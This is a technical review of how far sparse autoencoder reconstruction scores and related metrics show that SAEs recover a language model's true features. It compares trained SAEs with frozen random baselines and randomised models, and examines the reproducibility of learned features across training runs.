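The uniqueness theorems assume that each activation is a sum of at most k features plus a tiny error. The 11% to 20% that trained SAEs leave unexplained might come from rare features, dense signals that no sparse code can describe, or encoder errors. Only dense signals would violate this assumption, but the reconstruction score alone doesn't show whether they are the cause.

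Features in text also tend to occur together. Levine singles this out as the way network activations violate the classical assumptions. He says it is not yet known when the usual SAE loss, with its L1 penalty, recovers the true directions of these features and when it merges them. Garfinkle and Hillar's theorem allows some correlation, provided that the features also occur in enough different combinations.

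Researchers don't know the number of active features or the total number either. In Garfinkle and Hillar's theorem, a dictionary with too few atoms can't achieve the required error. A dictionary with too many may still contain most of the true features, but the guarantee can weaken quickly. If each feature occurs in r combinations, the theorem guarantees recovery of r − 1 fewer features for each surplus atom. In one of their constructions, r equals k. At the Gemma size, the guarantee would then disappear once the dictionary had 464 surplus atoms, or 0.6% too many.

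Finally, there may be no finite list of directions to find. Suppose a network represents the time of day as a point on a circle. Twelve evenly spaced atoms, with one active at a time, would explain about 97.7% of the variance of points spread evenly around it. Rotating all twelve together by any angle would give the same score, so no set of twelve is the right one. Shi and colleagues note that an SAE can return a reconstruction even when features violate its assumptions. They add that circles are hard to interpret because a layer that compresses correlated one-dimensional features can also produce them.

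### Recovery theorems for sparse autoencoders

The theorems so far apply to any dictionary that reconstructs well, whatever method produced it, but others concern SAEs specifically. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies a simple SAE with no biases, whose encoder rows are its atoms. It shows that this SAE can have the lowest possible error and the correct atoms but still return the wrong code.

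In one of their examples, three features in two dimensions point along (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), with strengths 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8. The last two partly cancel, so the activation is (0.5, 0.2). The SAE returns the strengths 0.5, 0.2 and 0. These reconstruct the activation exactly, but the second feature, which was the strongest, now appears weaker than the first, and the third is missing. No encoder could recover the original strengths from this activation alone, because it depends only on the difference between the second and third.

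Cui and colleagues prove that the SAE recovers the features when they are so sparse that almost every activation contains at most one. Their proof also requires the cosine between any two feature directions to be zero or negative. A d-dimensional space has room for at most 2d such directions, which is 4,608 for Gemma. The theorem therefore can't apply to 73,728 features in that space, however sparse they are.

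*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2025) instead proves that a particular training method, bias adaptation, finds the features. The method adjusts each latent's bias during training to keep the latent sparse without letting it switch off for good. If activations are random sums of a few features with non-negative strengths, and several further conditions hold, the method recovers every feature, even when there are more features than dimensions.

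For real language models, Chen and colleagues developed a variant that gives different groups of latents different target frequencies. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, it matched the best trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity among the methods they tested, and its features were more consistent between runs than TopK's. These experiments show that the method is practical, but they can't show that Qwen's activations meet the proof's assumptions.

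### A testable theory of atomic features

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) assume that a model's representations are exact sums of at most K features from a fixed list, and ask what SAEs should then find. They also assume a one-sided version of RIP, which prevents sparse codes from producing signals that are too short.

Peng and colleagues' first theorem extends the uniqueness result to dictionaries of other sizes. If every combination of K features occurs with sufficiently varied strengths, no exact dictionary can use fewer than K atoms per input. Any exact dictionary with fewer atoms in total than there are features must sometimes use at least 2K at once. Peng and colleagues concede that a reader could take such a strong conclusion as evidence against the starting assumption.

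Their second theorem concerns dictionaries that are too small to hold every feature. If such a dictionary has the right sparsity and its error is within a constant factor of the best possible for its size, it recovers the most common features. The theorem covers a feature that is active on a share p of inputs when

p ≥ C × T(m)

Here T(m) is the average number of features active per input, not counting the m most common features, and C is an unspecified constant. The theorem also requires that no feature always occurs with another, although a further theorem extends the result to some hierarchies, such as "jazz" within "music".

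This condition is strict, even though it seems to allow imperfect reconstruction. Since p can't exceed 1, T(m) can't exceed 1/C. If C is at least 1 and K is 128, at most one active feature in 128 can be missing from the dictionary on average. If all features contributed equally, the missing ones would account for about 0.8% of the variance. An SAE that leaves 15% of the variance unexplained would then either fall outside the theorem's range or be far from the best dictionary of its size.

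Peng and colleagues tested the theory's predictions on two models that turn whole texts into vectors, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 atoms. If small SAEs find the most common features, larger ones should contain them too. About 70% of the atoms in the 4,096-atom SAEs had a match with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each of the five larger SAEs. Chance can't explain this, since the best match among 131,072 random atoms would have a cosine similarity of about 0.08.

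SAEs trained on different collections of text should also share features that are common in both. Between 26% and 59% of atoms had matches across collections, compared with at most 15% of principal components. This is better evidence than agreement between runs on the same data, because a mixture caused by one collection's correlations may not appear in another. But the collections could share many correlations, and a match with a cosine of 0.7 leaves about half of an atom's squared length unmatched.

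The third prediction was that large SAEs would recover both general and specific features. On labelled examples of spelling, geography and biological species, SAEs with 65,000 or 131,000 atoms had the best average detection. In one case, a feature for words starting with "a" became harder to detect as the SAE grew, then easier again at the largest sizes. This dip disappeared when the smaller SAEs used as many active atoms as the largest, so too few active atoms may have caused it.

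These results fit the theory, but they test whether features persist, and other regularities in the data could persist too. They also come from embeddings of whole texts, so they may not carry over to a language model's activations for individual tokens.

### A unique best dictionary may still be hard to find

Even if only one dictionary fits the data, training still has to find it. Choosing the best k atoms for a signal is NP-hard even when the dictionary is known, so no efficient method is believed to exist for every case, and learning the dictionary at the same time makes the problem harder. Garfinkle and Hillar note that checking whether a dictionary satisfies the spark condition is also NP-hard, so in general researchers can't efficiently certify an answer after finding it.

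Recovering the dictionary is easier in special cases. Chen and colleagues cite a 2012 algorithm by Spielman, Wang and Wright that recovers both the dictionary and its codes in polynomial time when the codes are sparse enough. But that algorithm applies to dictionaries with as many atoms as dimensions, and a typical SAE has many times more atoms than dimensions.

SAE training uses gradient descent, which makes small improvements from a random starting point and can settle on a dictionary that isn't the best. In Korznikov and colleagues' first synthetic test, TopK succeeded on data where three other SAE types failed, which shows that an SAE can miss the true features even when the data contain enough information to find them.

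## What can a reconstruction score show, and how should it be reported?

The fully trained SAE on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B reconstructs the layer's activations with an explained variance (EV) of 0.852. This is above the 0.74 ceiling for data with no preferred direction, which is evidence that the activations have structure.

EV depends only on the activations and their reconstructions, so it doesn't show that the atoms are the network's own features, that the latents have meanings, or that the network uses the latents.

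### Measuring a score against a baseline

An EV of 0.852 means that the SAE removes 85.2% of the squared error left by returning the average activation every time. We can replace the average with any other baseline that has the same sparsity:

share of error removed = 1 − (1 − EV of the SAE) / (1 − EV of the baseline)

On layer 12, the SAE with frozen isotropic atoms leaves 0.570 of the variance unexplained and the trained SAE leaves 0.148. Training the atoms therefore removes 1 − 0.148/0.570, or 74%, of the baseline's error. The table gives the same calculation for the BatchTopK SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues trained. (All the shares are calculated here, as are later figures for which no paper is named.)

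| Activations | EV, fully trained | Error removed, against isotropic frozen atoms | Against covariance-matched frozen atoms | Against soft-frozen atoms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 12 | 0.852 | 74% | 66% | 31% |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 19 | 0.887 | 81% | 75% | 40% |
| Llama-3-8B, layer 16 | 0.805 | 73% | 66% | 35% |

The columns measure the benefit of training the atoms against different baselines. Isotropic atoms contain no information about the data, so the 74% measures everything that training added to the atoms' directions. By this measure, training appears to achieve most of what is possible. The 66% measures what training added beyond the overall shape of the data. Soft-frozen atoms can turn by up to 37 degrees during training, so the 31% measures only the benefit of letting them turn further. Calling the soft-frozen decoder a random baseline makes training look much less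 useful than it was.

Comparing shares can also show that a difference in EV is misleading. Llama's EV is 0.047 lower than that of Gemma's layer 12, but training removes almost the same share of the frozen baseline's error in both, so the lower EV doesn't mean that training worked less well on Llama.

The satellite embeddings give another example. Training the atoms removed a similar share of the frozen baseline's error on both, about 86% on AlphaEarth and 83% on Tessera. The EV gains alone, 0.19 on AlphaEarth and 0.38 on Tessera, make training look twice as useful on Tessera because AlphaEarth's frozen baseline already scored 0.78, which left less room for improvement.

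### Why d, m and k belong in the report

A random dictionary's score depends on d, m and k, so a reader who doesn't know all three can't tell whether an EV is impressive.

Most of the SAEs in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, for example, have 64 atoms per dimension and 32 active atoms. These settings stay the same across Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, while the activations grow from 512 dimensions to 4,096. With isotropic atoms and an untrained encoder, the predicted EV falls from 0.42 on the smallest model to 0.11 on the largest. An EV of 0.50 would therefore be slightly better than random on the smallest model and far better than random on the largest.

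The number of active atoms can matter even more. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained a ReLU SAE on Gemma-2-2B that recovered 99.3% of the language model's performance after only 5 million tokens, but its L0 was about 1,400, more than half the number of dimensions. Even 1,400 random atoms chosen without looking at the activation would capture about 61% of its squared length, given the best coefficients. The 99.3% is much less impressive than the same score at an L0 of 160.

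Performance recovered also needs a better baseline than replacing every activation with zeros, which damages the language model badly. A frozen random dictionary with the same L0 would be a more demanding baseline.

### Frozen SAEs on interpretability, probing and editing

Researchers use other tests to find out whether latents have meanings and whether changing them affects the network. Korznikov and colleagues ran three such tests on trained and frozen SAEs.

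To measure interpretability, they took 200 latents at random from each SAE, leaving out any that almost never activated. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, described each latent from up to 15 texts, and a separate copy used the description to predict which of 100 texts would activate it. Half of the 100 texts activated the latent, so guessing would score 0.5.

The probing test trains a simple classifier on a single latent, the one whose average activation differs most between texts with and without a concept, such as a profession or a news topic. Another version uses the best five latents.

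The editing test copies some latent values from one subject to another, for example from "Tokyo" to "Paris". A trained mask selects which values to copy. The edit succeeds if the language model then outputs Japan as the country Paris is in, but still outputs French as the language spoken there. The score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same.

Korznikov and colleagues say in their abstract that the baselines match trained SAEs on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), probing (0.69 against 0.72) and editing (0.73 against 0.72). These figures come from more than one baseline. The probing figure is for a frozen decoder with covariance-matched atoms, and the editing figure is for the soft-frozen decoder. The interpretability figure also appears to be for the soft-frozen decoder, although the body of the paper gives that decoder's average as 0.88.

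The table shows the BatchTopK results on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B.

| SAE version | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder, isotropic | 0.669 | 0.768 | 0.562 |
| Frozen decoder, covariance-matched | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen encoder, isotropic | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

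No baseline does well on every test. The covariance-matched decoder comes closest to the trained SAE on probing but has the lowest editing score. The soft-frozen decoder matches the trained SAE on editing but has the lowest score on five-latent probing.

Editing scores also look better than they are, because an edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5 for leaving all the other facts alone, even though it would never change the intended one. On layer 12, the trained SAE scores 0.220 above 0.5 and the covariance-matched decoder only 0.054 above it. On layer 19 and on Llama, the trained SAEs score between 0.51 and 0.53 and the strictly frozen SAEs between 0.48 and 0.50, so the test can hardly distinguish any SAE from making no change.

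Korznikov and colleagues tested whether the trained SAE scored significantly higher than each baseline, so we can separate the results for the soft-frozen decoder from those for the baselines with strictly frozen parts.

| Baseline | Comparisons | Trained SAE significantly better on EV | On one-latent probing | On editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder or encoder strictly frozen | 24 | 24 | 19 | 20 |
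| Soft-frozen decoder | 6 | 6 | 2 | 0 |

The trained SAE always has significantly higher explained variance. On probing and editing, it usually beats the strictly frozen baselines but rarely beats the soft-frozen decoder, whose atoms are partly trained. Korznikov and colleagues write that roughly a quarter of the probing and editing gaps are not significant, but by their own counts it is 19 out of 60, or about a third. More than half of these involve the soft-frozen decoder.

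Some of the gaps that aren't statistically significant may still be real. On layer 19, for instance, the trained BatchTopK SAE scored 0.806 on one-latent probing and the soft-frozen version scored 0.758, but the difference was not statistically significant.

It also matters which part of the SAE is random. Interpretability and probing depend on when a latent switches on, which the encoder determines. An SAE with a frozen random decoder still has a trained encoder, so its latents can learn to respond to meaningful patterns even though their atoms stay random.

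The frozen encoder is a more direct test of random latents, because each one responds to a fixed random direction and training adjusts only its threshold. In the BatchTopK version, about 30% of the latents scored above 0.7 for interpretability. Its one-latent probing score was 0.638, lower than the trained SAE's but well above guessing. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that in a dictionary with tens of thousands of latents, some will track any given concept by chance. That is a plausible explanation for the frozen encoder's scores, but when the decoder is frozen, the trained encoder could be responsible instead.

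### From a claim about SAEs to a claim about metrics

In the February 2026 version of their paper, Korznikov and colleagues concluded that current SAEs are not a reliable way to break down a model's internal mechanisms. In the abstract listed for ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, they conclude more narrowly that current metrics are not enough to certify that an SAE has learned meaningful features, and they offer their baselines for future evaluations.

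They also changed their description of the synthetic test. The February abstract says SAEs recovered only 9% of the true features. The later one says three out of four SAE types recovered 7–9%, which is consistent with TopK's 43%. Both versions give the same three pairs of scores and say that the baselines match trained SAEs.

The evidence better supports the narrower conclusion. If a frozen SAE and a trained one score similarly on a test, the test doesn't distinguish them, but the trained SAE may still have found features that the test can't detect. Korznikov and colleagues had already said in the February version that they didn't intend their results as a verdict on SAEs in general.

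In an appendix to the later version, Korznikov and colleagues make a stronger argument, one that accounts for the possibility that SAEs represent features with groups of latents instead of single ones. The best baselines trailed the trained SAEs by only 3.0% to 7.9% on five-latent probing, and Korznikov and colleagues take this as evidence that even groups of trained latents are not much more meaningful than groups of baseline latents.

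Those percentages make the gaps look small. The 7.9% is the relative difference between accuracies of 0.900 and 0.829 on layer 19, where the trained SAE was wrong 10% of the time and the best baseline 17%. A concept might also need more than five latents.

### Sparse autoencoders on untrained language models

Comparing an SAE with random dictionaries can't show whether the structure its atoms fit comes from the language model's training.

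*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, an ICLR 2026 paper, tested this by training ordinary SAEs on Pythia models with random weights. The researchers redrew every weight matrix with the same mean and variance as the trained one, redrew everything except the matrices that turn tokens into vectors and back, or used the weights from before training began.

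They also included a control that removed the structure from the input by giving a trained model a new random vector each time a token appeared, even when the token was repeated.

The researchers then scored 100 latents from each SAE. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 described each latent, then used the description to judge whether highlighted tokens had activated that latent. On Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the trained and randomised models overlapped, while the control scored close to guessing. Explained variance was often far lower for the control than for the other models. Interpretability scores separated trained from randomised models better at small sizes, such as Pythia-70M.

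A random network could produce these results because the text itself has sparse structure. Suppose the input to a layer is a sparse sum of directions, x = Ds. Multiplying it by any matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)s

The output has the same sparse code s, but its directions are now the columns of WD. A random matrix therefore preserves the sparse structure without any training. In small experiments, the researchers also found signs that random networks can make their inputs sparser, but they left open which effect is more important.

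Trained and randomised models did differ in how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens. In trained models, the spread increased in later layers, as one would expect if latents there respond to more abstract properties. In randomised models, it generally stayed low, so their latents tended to respond to one or a few particular tokens. These latents are easy to describe, which may be why they get good interpretability scores.

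Some of the structure that raises an EV above the ceiling may come from the text rather than from anything the network learned. The researchers don't claim, though, that SAEs on trained models find nothing more than SAEs on random ones.

### Whether another run finds the same features

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, compared two SAEs for Pythia-160M. Both had 32,768 latents and were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. Only their random starting weights differed.

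An algorithm paired each latent in one SAE with a different latent in the other to maximize their average similarity. It ran once on the encoder rows and once on the atoms. A latent counted as shared if both runs gave it the same partner and both cosines were at least 0.7. By chance, an atom's best match would have a cosine of only about 0.15.

By this definition, the two SAEs shared 42% of their latents. SAEs with 131,072 latents on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the latents in a typical SAE had no match in any of the other eight.

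Many of the unmatched latents were still interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 on an automated test. The latent paired with it in the other SAE responded to short groups of characters inside longer words. A single training run can therefore miss features that look meaningful.

Paulo and Belrose found less overlap between runs when the SAEs had more latents or more active latents, both of which normally improve reconstruction. A researcher who chose the SAE with the highest EV could therefore get a less reproducible dictionary. Longer training increased the overlap, and ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty were more consistent than TopK SAEs.

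In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found more agreement between training runs. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2, each with 16,384 atoms and 64 active at a time. On average, an atom from one run had a match with a cosine of at least 0.7 in about 75% of the other runs. Most atoms reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none.

The higher figure may be due to the smaller dictionary, the different model and layer, or the matching rule, which compared atoms but not encoder rows. Allowing several atoms to share a partner made little difference, since one-to-one matching gave almost the same results.

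Gerasimov and colleagues then switched off stable and unstable latents to see how much each group contributed to reconstruction. They switched off four times as many unstable latents as stable ones, because unstable latents are active less often. Switching off the unstable latents still changed EV only slightly, while switching off the stable ones reduced it substantially. EV therefore mainly measures the stable part of the dictionary.

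Together, the unstable atoms occupied a region with fewer effective dimensions than the stable atoms did, and other runs found much the same region, so the unstable atoms weren't simply noise. The SAEs seem to share this region but divide it into different directions, as can happen when features always occur together.

Learning reproducible latents also takes more data than reconstructing activations well. Ghosh and colleagues trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and compared each with one trained on 500 million. The SAEs trained on less data often reconstructed activations nearly as well as the 500-million-token SAE. The table shows how often matching by atoms and matching by encoder rows gave the same partner on Gemma-2-2B, and how many latents met Paulo and Belrose's stricter definition of shared.

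| Training tokens | BatchTopK, same partner | BatchTopK, shared | ReLU, same partner | ReLU, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% | 76.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% | 83.1% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% | 85.3% | 47.3% |

Even these figures may be too high as estimates of agreement between independent runs. Ghosh and colleagues give three examples of matched latents, and in two of them the latent has the same position in both dictionaries (numbers 2,782 and 1,507). Such a coincidence would be very unlikely if the SAEs had started from different random weights. If they started from the same weights, some of the agreement could come from those weights rather than from training. In the extreme case, two SAEs with decoders frozen at the same random atoms would have identical dictionaries without having learned any atoms. A test of reproducibility should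 therefore use a different random seed to initialize each SAE.

Ghosh and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, an SAE trained on part of the data will eventually find the same features as one trained on all of it. Two of the conditions are that only one set of features minimises the loss and that training gets close to the minimum. Nobody has established either condition for language models.

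### A four-step protocol and its gaps

Korznikov and colleagues recommend the following steps for anyone who wants to use standard metrics as evidence that a new type of SAE has learned meaningful features:

1. Train three baselines with the same data and settings as the new SAE. Use covariance-matched atoms for the frozen decoder, and isotropic directions for the frozen encoder and the soft-frozen decoder.
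2. Evaluate the new SAE and the baselines on every metric that supports the claim.
3. Use several seeds where possible, to check that the gaps are stable.
4. Interpret the gap on each metric separately instead of giving a single pass or fail.

The protocol is practical for a research group. Running the new SAE and three baselines with three seeds each would take about 144 GPU-hours, at about 12 GPU-hours per run. The fourth step would also prevent the confusion caused by the three headline pairs, if researchers name the baseline used for each number.

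The protocol doesn't include reporting d, m and the measured L0, which readers need to compare scores between papers. It also leaves out a baseline, the frozen decoder with isotropic atoms. This decoder scores lower than the covariance-matched one, but it is the only baseline whose EV we can predict before training, so a score far below the prediction would suggest that something had gone wrong.

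Such a check is useful because any new SAE looks good next to a failed baseline. The JumpReLU baseline on Llama, for example, had an EV of 0.000 on every seed. A researcher following the four steps could count a failure like that as a large and stable advantage for the new SAE. Reporting the share of latents that never activate would expose the problem, and so would tuning the baseline's settings separately.

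The third step uses different seeds to test whether the scores are stable. Researchers could also test whether the features are stable by comparing the atoms and encoder rows from the same runs, which would take little extra work. To find out how much of the structure comes from the language model's training, they would also need to train SAEs on a randomised copy of the model, a step the protocol doesn't include.

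Korznikov and colleagues say that substantially outperforming the baselines would be stronger evidence of meaningful features. It would not be proof, because atoms that mix several features can beat random atoms on every metric in the protocol. To detect such mixing, researchers need data with known features, such as the synthetic activations on which Korznikov and colleagues tested their own SAEs. The four steps don't include such a test.
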